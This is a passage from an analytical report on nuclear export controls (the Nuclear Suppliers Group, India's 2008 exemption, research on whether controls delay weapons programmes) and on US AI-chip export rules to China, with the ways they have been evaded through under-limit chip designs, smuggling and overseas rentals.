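If the American account is right, North Korea had turned an old British design into something it could export. Syria would have needed neither enriched fuel nor heavy water, two of the items that suppliers watch most closely. North Korea was outside both the treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the only export rules that applied to it were United Nations sanctions, which it ignored.

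### Russian reactors and fuel for India

India sought acceptance for its programme rather than customers. The 1992 rule requiring full-scope safeguards should have ended India's nuclear imports, because India refused to open its military facilities to inspectors. Russia still sold it two reactors, arguing that it had signed an agreement with India in 1988, before the rule existed.

The United States asked Russia to show that the 1988 agreement contained an actual contract for the reactors. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017), Russia produced no such document. In 2001 Russia also shipped the fuel for Tarapur under the disputed exception for reactor safety.

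Russia suspended the fuel shipments in 2004, then resumed them in 2006 under the same exception. Few members objected this time. The United States was in a weak position to object because it had announced its own plan for nuclear trade with India in 2005.

### How India won its exemption

President Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, set out that plan in July 2005. India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civil ones to IAEA inspectors and bring its export controls into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It also agreed to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, the United States would change its law and ask the group to make an exception.

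Sood, a former Indian diplomat, describes three years of negotiation. The US Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006. In India, the agreement split the governing coalition, which narrowly survived a confidence vote. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in late August 2008 without reaching a decision. It met again two weeks later and agreed after telephone calls between leaders and heavy American pressure on the doubters.

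The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India's military facilities stay closed to inspectors. The exemption leaves in place the group's stricter rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, which have excluded India since 2011 because it is not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members can consult if they have concerns, but the exemption does not end automatically if India tests another nuclear weapon.

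The United States at first considered asking for an exemption based on criteria that any state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could try to meet. According to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia instead insisted on an exception for India alone. Pakistan therefore had no standard to meet, and China could easily complain of discrimination.

### The case for and against the exemption

Supporters of an exemption for India argued that the controls had already failed to stop the country, which had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, and that keeping it out would not take those weapons away. An exemption, they said, would at least put more of its reactors under inspection and commit it to the suppliers' export rules. Under its separation plan, India placed 14 of 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards.

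Sood also cites India's "impeccable" record of not spreading nuclear technology. India exploited its agreements with Canada and the United States to make its first nuclear explosive, and probably bought heavy water in secret. But it had no equivalent of the Khan network, and in 2005 it passed a law covering brokers, transshipment and unlisted goods. Because the group worries about new suppliers, this record was the strongest argument for accepting India.

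Opponents objected that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for civil trade, while India would get the trade and keep its weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the most critical members. Opponents also argued that India, which was short of uranium at the time, could import fuel for its civil reactors and save its own uranium for weapons or for the eight reactors closed to inspectors.

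In *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis at Seoul National University, Choi (2012) sees the American deal with India as part of a longer pattern. Choi compared nuclear exports to India, North Korea and South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed hard for India's business and weakened their safeguards conditions to win it. The Soviet Union had no rival supplier in North Korea and paid little attention to the risk. In South Korea, where competition was moderate, the United States persuaded Canada to keep its terms strict and helped block a French sale of reprocessing technology.

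Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but the first resembles what happened in 2008, when the United States, France and Russia all hoped to sell India reactors. Sood denies that reactor sales drove the American decision and says the aim was a new relationship with India. Hibbs thinks both motives mattered. Some American strategists openly described the deal as a way to offset China's growing power, and the nuclear industry believed Indian forecasts of a tenfold expansion by 2020.

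The inspections were of limited benefit because India could still make weapons material in the facilities it kept outside them. The exemption's larger benefit was that it tied India more closely to the suppliers' rules. But governments had also shown that a state could defy the group for three decades and then negotiate an exception if it became important enough. Few states could repeat this, because few have a market and a strategic position like India's.

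### China's reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and did not get it, but China supplied it with reactors anyway. When China joined the group in 2004, it declared that it would finish a second power reactor at Chashma, keep supplying the first, and provide fuel and services to a few older facilities. Members accepted these as existing commitments, and the declaration mentioned no new reactors.

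In 2010 China told the group that it would also build a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma, and claimed that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. That May, China's foreign ministry still described full-scope safeguards as a condition of Chinese nuclear exports. Both statements could be true only if the reactors belonged to an agreement made before China joined the group, but Sood dates the agreements for them to 2009. Like Russia in the case of India, China showed the other members no contract to support its claim.

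China later announced another reactor at Chashma and two at Karachi. The United States formally disputed China's claim from 2010, but the group eventually stopped pursuing the matter. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so the sales probably did less for Pakistan's weapons than for China's standing as an exporter. But the requirement for full-scope safeguards no longer restrained either of the main states it was meant for.

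It is hard to say how much the Indian exemption contributed to China's reactor sales to Pakistan. According to Hibbs, Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China already planned to sell more reactors but would not announce the sales until the American deal with India had gone through. China also had its own reasons to sell, including gaining access to a Pakistani port and showing other customers a working export. The exemption probably did more to make the sales easier to defend than to motivate them.

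### What India gained

India has bought less under the exemption than either side expected. Hibbs (2024) reports in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that India has signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier countries, but the dozen or so American and French reactors it planned have not been built. Officials from the supplier countries told him that India's liability law was the biggest obstacle. Costs had also risen, and the foreign firms had problems of their own.

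India replaced its liability law in December 2025, and a delegation of 20 American nuclear executives visited the following May (ETV Bharat, *US Energy Official Briefs Nuclear Industry Delegation Ahead Of India Visit*, 2026). The head of the American nuclear industry's lobby group told Indian journalists that the new law seemed to settle the liability problem (ETV Bharat, *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US*, 2026). By August the government was preparing to let private and foreign investors into the sector (The Express Tribune, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*, 2026).

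India has benefited more from access to uranium so far, though that has also come slowly. Australia made a nuclear agreement with India in 2015 but did not finish the arrangements for long-term exports until July 2026 (ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026)).

### Consensus among rivals

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union kept their rivalry out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons. Hibbs, who interviewed officials from member governments in 2017, found that this restraint had weakened. Russia, China and the United States had each used the group to help a partner or hold back a competitor, most often over India.

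President Obama backed India's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in late 2010, and members began discussing it the next year. The group's guidance lists five factors for judging a candidate: whether it can supply controlled goods, follows the guidelines, enforces them in law, supports non-proliferation, and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional nuclear-free zone. India clearly fails only the last. Members must consider these factors but need not treat them as requirements. France was a founding member even though it had not yet joined the treaty.

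India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016. The United States lobbied hard for India, but members meeting in Seoul that June made no decision and agreed only to keep discussing countries outside the treaty (World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016)). China's objections had shifted. It first called for equal treatment of India and Pakistan, then linked India's entry to China's own exclusion from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports. Later it insisted that India join the treaty, which India could do only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

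Some members believed that China's real concern was its rivalry with India, and that it did not want to help India's campaign for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Because a new member would gain a veto, Rafael Grossi, then an Argentine diplomat, obtained India's agreement in principle not to block Pakistan if India joined first. But one government objected to the procedure, and others thought the plan favoured India.

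China's open opposition may also spare other governments from refusing India themselves. Hibbs reported in 2024, citing unnamed officials, that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not yet want to admit India or Pakistan, although some of them publicly supported India. The officials were concerned about India's conduct, which one called "difficult", in the three other export-control groups it had joined since 2016. They also worried about Pakistan's short record of running export controls and its continuing trade with China.

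CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, listed strategic legitimacy and access to advanced nuclear technology among India's reasons for wanting to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership would help India more with legitimacy than with access, because India can already import civil reactors and fuel under its exemption, and the 2011 conditions would bar it from buying enrichment and reprocessing technology even as a member.

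Neither country had joined by July 2026. Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's application in June (The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*), and Australia repeated its support in July. Tropepi mentioned neither application when he reported on the group's work that May. The group has taken no membership decision since 2018, according to Hibbs, and Jordan and Namibia are also waiting. The consensus rule that keeps India out also protects its 2008 exemption, since all members would have to agree to withdraw it.

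## How far the controls have delayed or stopped nuclear programmes

Export controls would be most successful in a country whose leaders wanted a bomb, saw how hard it would be to buy the equipment, and never started. Such a decision leaves little trace, because nobody applies for a licence, customs officers have nothing to seize, and the leaders may never write down their reasons. Historians therefore know much more about programmes that got around the controls than about those the controls prevented.

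Every study of the controls' effect has to estimate what would have happened without them. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which criticises American non-proliferation policy as costly and alarmist, accepts that the case for that policy is "hard to prove or disprove".

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred the countries that depend most on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The governments that go ahead anyway are those with the least to lose, so sanctions usually fail against them. A count of imposed sanctions therefore includes mostly failures and leaves out the countries that were deterred. The record of export controls may be misleading in the same way, if governments that need foreign suppliers decide against a programme while those with their own industry or a willing partner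 carry on.

Export controls do not account for every country without a bomb, because some of those countries already have the technology to make weapons material. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, points out that only a handful of countries have acquired this technology, and that they have tended to put off building weapons or decide against it. Japan, for example, has enrichment and reprocessing plants but no weapons.

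Specialists disagree even about well-documented programmes. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), whose history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes draws on archives, believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that Iraq's scientists were stuck and that Saddam had largely given up on them. He also objects to asking what would have happened without the invasion, because the same leader who wanted the bomb chose to invade Kuwait, and it is hard to imagine one decision without the other.

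### Help from other governments

Researchers can partly get around the counterfactual problem by comparing states that received foreign help with similar states that did not. If help makes a bomb more likely, withholding it should make one less likely. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) makes this comparison for 156 countries between 1945 and 2000.

He studied "sensitive assistance", which he defines as helping a country build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Help with reactors did not count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000.

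Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is in a given year if it has not happened yet. He allowed for differences in income, industry, military rivalries, alliances, political systems and trade. The model gave sensitive assistance a coefficient of 2.093, which translates into a ratio of risks:

risk with assistance ÷ risk without assistance = e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

This is an increase of 711 percent. When Kroenig included only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the ratio fell to about 4.4. The lower figure is more useful for judging export controls because it compares states already trying to build a bomb. But its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.1 to 17, so assistance may have made almost no difference or an enormous one.

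The result also depends on very few countries. It held when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but he reports in a note that it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two of them.

Another difficulty is that suppliers choose whom to help. In related research, Kroenig found that governments are more likely to give sensitive assistance to a state that shares an enemy with them. Such a state may also be unusually determined to get a bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, and the estimated effect became larger. However, he could match countries only on measurable factors such as income and rivalries, not on determination.

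Even if Kroenig is right, his study is more relevant to government policy than to licensing. France chose to help Israel and China chose to help Pakistan, and neither country's licensing office would have stopped a transfer that its own government wanted. The study therefore supports efforts to persuade governments not to share sensitive technology, but it cannot show how much a programme is set back when private firms are barred from selling it equipment such as pumps.

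In the same model, industrial capacity had a larger effect than assistance. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 30 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons that other countries had. Suppliers cannot take that capacity away, so refusing to help will probably matter most in countries with little industry.

### Reactors and other civil help

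For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor adds to the risk, because it gives a country knowledge it can later use for weapons.

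If Fuhrmann is right, the civil trade that the Nuclear Suppliers Group offers in return for inspections undermines what those inspections are meant to achieve.

Four critics, including Kroenig, disputed the finding in the same journal the following year. In Kroenig's earlier models, countries that had received foreign help with a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that some countries may have accepted the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), giving up the option of a bomb in return for civil technology.

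Fuhrmann and Kroenig may disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted civil nuclear agreements, some of which led to little trade, while Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor. A government that is considering weapons also has a reason to seek civil agreements, so an agreement may be a sign of its interest in a bomb rather than the cause.

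Miller sides with the sceptics in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that nuclear energy gives a country useful skills, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The evidence better supports this view for countries that accept full-scope safeguards. The view is less reassuring about early cases such as India, which received a reactor without those safeguards.

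### Competition among suppliers

India is also central to the work of Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University in Turkey. Her *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that competition among suppliers helps buyers get a bomb, because a supplier that insists on strict conditions may lose the sale to one that does not. She says the great powers can prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel, but only if their own rivalry is not too intense. She sees the Nuclear Suppliers Group as such a cartel.

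Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of new nuclear powers in three periods. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. The rate fell from about one every four years to one every eight, then to one in 24. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after suppliers began to cooperate in 1975.

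In the 1950s, India played suppliers off against one another. In 1955 its nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could offer. Gheorghe believes that a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology were essential to India's 1974 explosion, but Kroenig does not list India as a recipient of sensitive assistance. Because there are so few nuclear powers to study, a disagreement about one can noticeably change a statistical result.

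South Korea provides the strongest evidence that suppliers have stopped a nuclear programme. In the early 1970s it tried to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. It continued some enrichment experiments, but its scientists realised they could not make enough material for a bomb, and the president ended the effort by 1981.

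This success owed more to American pressure than to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the group was still drafting. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence as well as its reactors. The same refusal would have been much less effective against a country that could do without American help.

Gheorghe's broader comparison has a similar weakness, because many things changed between her three periods. The NPT came into force, American alliances deepened, and fewer governments seemed to want a bomb. She also credits the group with restraining sales in the 1980s, when it was not meeting. It may have done so, since members could follow the guidelines without meeting, but the lack of meetings makes it harder to separate the group's influence from that of the United States.

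Gheorghe's sales figures also cover only complete facilities, not parts, so they miss the kind of trade that Pakistan's centrifuge programme relied on. They show convincingly that suppliers stopped selling whole enrichment and reprocessing plants, but buyers could still have obtained the technology in other ways. She treats North Korea and Iran as exceptions because they bought from Pakistan, which was outside the group, but the controls most needed to stop determined buyers like these.

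Less competition among suppliers does not guarantee caution either, as Choi's North Korean case showed, because the remaining supplier may not care what the buyer is doing.

### Projects begun before and after 1970

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans compares 17 projects in which a country's leaders decided to build a bomb. He measures the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapon if there was no test. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average.

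| Projects | Years to a bomb, or to abandonment |
|---|---|
| Begun before 1970 and succeeded | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, Israel 15, India 10 |
| Begun since 1970 and succeeded | Pakistan 18, South Africa 5, North Korea 29 |
| Begun since 1970 and abandoned | Libya 33, South Korea 8, Yugoslavia 13, Brazil 12, Iraq 9, Syria 6 |
| Begun since 1970, outcome uncertain | Iran, 26 years when Hymans made the list |

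These figures seem to favour the controls, since the NPT came into force in 1970 and suppliers began to organise soon afterwards. The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but that does not show what caused it. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 17 projects, the probability that the first seven would all succeed would have been about 1 in 160.

The longer average is weaker evidence than the lower success rate because it rests on only three projects:

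(18 + 5 + 29) ÷ 3 ≈ 17.3 years

Without North Korea, the average would be 11.5 years. North Korea's 29 years include about eight when an agreement with the United States kept its reactor shut, and the three between its 2006 test, which Hymans counts as a failure, and its 2009 test. South Africa took five years, less than most of the early projects.

The kind of country trying to build a bomb also changed. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China took an average of 5.6 years to build one. Israel and India, the other two early successes, averaged 12.5 years, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet exist. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967, which would reduce the two countries' average to 9.5 years. Part of the increase after 1970 may therefore have occurred because the countries that began trying later had fewer scientists and less industry.

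Controls could raise the average time nuclear projects take without slowing any project down. If they discouraged the most capable countries from starting, the remaining projects would be in less capable countries and would take longer. But an alliance with the United States could have discouraged the same countries and raised the average in the same way.

It is also hard to credit export controls with ending the abandoned projects. South Korea gave in to American pressure, Iraq lost a war, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor. Controls may have slowed some of these projects enough for other governments to act, but Hymans's average cannot show this because it covers only successful projects.

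Hymans himself doubts that the controls caused the slowdown. He argues that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, yet projects were already struggling in the 1970s and 1980s. The dates in his list support him, since five of the ten later projects began before the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, and only Syria's began after the reforms of 1992.

His argument is stronger against the formal rules than against supply pressure in general, because governments could cause delays before they had a good set of common rules. The United States had helped block South Korea's reprocessing plant by 1976, and Britain had begun to control inverters in 1978.

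### Whether management matters more

Hymans thinks bad management was the main reason for the slowdown. Building a bomb requires large numbers of scientists and engineers to solve difficult problems together, and they do this best when political leaders let them make the technical decisions. Most of the early projects were in countries whose institutions protected experts from political interference. Many later ones were under rulers who could interfere as they liked, promote loyal people over competent ones, and demand impossible results.

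Neither money nor experience explains the difference. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. The countries that built a bomb had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed (both in 1990 international dollars). Nearly all the countries that began programmes after 1970 had already run a research reactor, unlike the first nuclear powers.

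China is an awkward case for this theory, because Mao Zedong's government was poor and often hostile to experts. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected the scientists and finished three years ahead of schedule. This is plausible, but good management is easier to recognise once a project has succeeded. China also received parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1960, so Kroenig counts the same success as evidence that foreign assistance helps.

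Montgomery, who stresses skills that engineers can learn only through practice, goes further than Hymans, arguing in a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, that foreign assistance can hold a programme back. Combining Kroenig's list of recipients with Hymans's timelines gives this view some support. The four successful projects that received sensitive assistance (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) took almost 18 years on average, compared with less than six years for the six that received none.

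This comparison does not prove that assistance slowed anyone down, because countries that were having more difficulty may have been more likely to seek it. The countries that managed without assistance included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which were better able to build a bomb to begin with. North Korea's project was already 17 years old when it started receiving Pakistani help in 1997.

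The kind of assistance probably matters more than whether a country received any. Kroenig describes Chinese technicians who stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully working. They could pass on practical skills and correct mistakes. Libya, by contrast, made little progress with what Khan's network sold it. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* attributes this largely to mismanagement and weak institutions.

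Bad management and export controls can also reinforce each other, as Kemp accepts. A badly run organisation may lose years over a denied part for which a competent one might find a substitute. There may therefore be no general answer to whether management or supply mattered more.

### Controls as a source of warning

Buying abroad can also expose a programme, as Pakistan's order for inverters did. Licensing rules make exposure more likely because they require firms to report orders and ask about the customer.

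The warning is most likely when a programme buys many parts from private firms, any of which may disclose the purchases. Help from a single friendly government can reduce the warning. France gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design. By the time American intelligence understood how far Israel had got, the United States had few ways to stop it. Kroenig counts this ability to avoid outside pressure among the main benefits of sensitive assistance.

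It is hard to know how often purchases reveal a nuclear programme. Kroenig assumes that secret transfers usually become known within a few years, but nobody can count the transfers that have stayed secret. Khan's network lasted much longer. Iraq's purchases in Europe produced many warning signs, but governments failed to put them together before the 1991 war.

Home production removes many of these signs, as Pollack and Kemp warned in North Korea's case. Governments that want both to deny equipment and to watch the buyer therefore face a dilemma. A refusal may slow a programme for several years, but if it leads the state to make the part itself, governments may have no further orders to monitor.

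Governments can reduce the conflict by watching a suspicious order before they block it, or by letting a disabled item go through, as American investigators did with the switches bound for Pakistan, but they may lose track of the shipment. They can also look for orders for goods further back in the supply chain, such as special metals and machine tools, although these have more innocent buyers and so produce more false alarms.

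### How much the evidence can support

The strongest evidence that controls cause delay comes from individual programmes. India had a reactor waiting for heavy water, and Pakistan had to look for other suppliers when governments blocked parts for its centrifuges. Such records can show that a refusal delayed an item, but they are weaker evidence that it delayed the bomb, because a missing part matters only if the rest of the project is ready for it. No study gives a reliable average for how many years controls add.

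In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that supply controls have important secondary effects even when they do not directly stop a programme. Leaders repeatedly choose whether to speed up, slow down or stop, and setbacks can influence those choices, so even an uncertain delay may matter. Other governments can also use the time gained, as they did with Libya, but with Pakistan the United States put its need for help in Afghanistan first.

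There is also good evidence that controls raise costs, since buyers have paid middlemen, set up false companies and built less efficient equipment. But higher costs alone have rarely persuaded a determined government to give up. Particular cases strongly support the claim that controls help governments detect programmes and purchases, though no one can tell from the record what share they catch.

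The value of requiring inspections is harder to measure. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but countries that do not want nuclear weapons are also more willing to join. Inspections give other governments information about declared facilities, and Gheorghe's sales data suggest that suppliers have largely kept to their policy of restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Neither point rules out that a state could build a secret plant of its own.

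The evidence that the controls can stop a nuclear programme permanently is the weakest. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite repeated refusals from suppliers, and Iran built a large enrichment industry. South Korea comes closest to a lasting success, but the United States could threaten the country's reactor programme and their alliance as well as deny it a reprocessing plant.

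## AI chip controls and the ways round them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. One agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issues the rules, so they can change much faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, which 48 governments have to agree on. BIS has tightened the rules several times. It also dropped one large rule without enforcing it, and since January 2026 it has considered licences for some sales that it used to refuse.

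Chinese companies have got round the controls by buying chips designed to fall just under the limits, buying smuggled chips, and renting computing power in other countries. Only smuggling has clearly been illegal throughout.

### What the rules cover

The first rule, which BIS issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022), it also barred Americans anywhere from supporting Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips. The rule applied to some foreign goods made with American technology as well, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips.

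BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, sets out how to calculate it. In simplified form:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A data-centre chip rated at 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The rating is the number of operations the chip can do a second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is 15,832.

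In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). The United States was therefore trying to stop China from making its own advanced chips as well as from importing them.

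The Biden administration went much further in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for favoured countries and small orders. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready. For the next eighteen months, companies in Singapore and many other countries could still buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence.

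The abandoned worldwide rule also left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply chips to any company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries elsewhere. The worldwide rule had moved this requirement into a section of the regulations that BIS was no longer fully enforcing. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied.

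BIS replaced the worldwide rule on 19 November 2026, according to its online notice, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The new rule took effect at once, though BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. There is an exception for customers headquartered in the United States, provided BIS receives the required monthly reports (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, but BIS exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is.

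### Chips designed just under the limit

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, one on its processing performance and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China. They kept most of the processing power of its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so Nvidia could sell them legally.

BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the limit on data exchange, so high processing performance alone required a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which divides a chip's performance rating by its area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that, without this test, a company could match the restricted chips by buying a larger number of small ones and combining them.

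Nvidia then designed the H20, with a rating about 15 percent of the H100's. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. That comparison counts only processing speed, so it understates the H20's capability for some purposes. The H20 could read its memory faster than an H100 could, and a chip answering users' questions often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

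The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the H20 itself.

Buyers for Iran's nuclear programme also looked for goods just under a listed limit, but they had to find existing products. Nvidia, a large company with some of the world's best engineers, redesigned its AI chips to fit the rule. This was legal, and BIS could tighten the limits only after seeing what Nvidia had made. The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year, and the H20 for slightly longer.

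A Chinese company could also design a chip itself and hire a foreign factory to make it. The factory must now presume that many advanced chips are controlled. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways factories and packaging firms could rebut that presumption by showing that a chip fell below the limits. A Chinese designer will generally need BIS's approval first. These controls do not affect chips that Huawei has made inside China.

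### Diversion through intermediaries

The largest smuggling case so far concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for $2.5 billion worth of servers to go to another company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. They specify only $510 million worth as having reached China, in April and May 2025. They also allege that the other company could not have stored or used so many servers itself. The charges have not been proved in court.

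The other very large case has not led to an American indictment. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 does not prove that the rest went to China. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, including Megaspeed over possible false declarations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. The United States put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped its sales.

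Some smaller cases are better documented. One defendant's plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI believes reached China. The Justice Department brought another case in November 2025 over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

Trade and procurement records provide evidence independent of prosecutors. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that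 passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

All 50 shipments together were worth about half of one percent of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro allegations. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings are still useful because they identify some of the final users, who usually remain unknown in the larger cases.

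Export-controlled chips are legal to sell inside China, so resellers there can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online in mid-2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and one vendor told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Sellers' claims about stock and past orders are weak evidence, since they want customers to think they can deliver. But journalists also saw contracts and photographs of restricted chips in China.

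The governments of countries that the chips pass through have their own interests. Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving the country. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister has promised action against companies that use Singapore to evade them and has offered to help with American checks.

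He also warned against reading too much into sales figures. Nvidia reported 22 percent of its global chip revenue as coming from Singapore, yet customers there used only about 1 percent of the chips, according to figures for 2025 in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The prime minister said most of the other chips went straight to their final destinations without entering Singapore. A multinational company can place an order through its Singapore office for a data centre in another country, so the difference between the two figures does not measure smuggling.

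### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based these figures on estimates of how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many were on sale in China.

For the supply side, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total for allegations that might be false and for smuggling that nobody had discovered. Its middle assumptions were that reports were 80 percent accurate and that investigators had detected a quarter of the trade. Applying these two figures alone would give:

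282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

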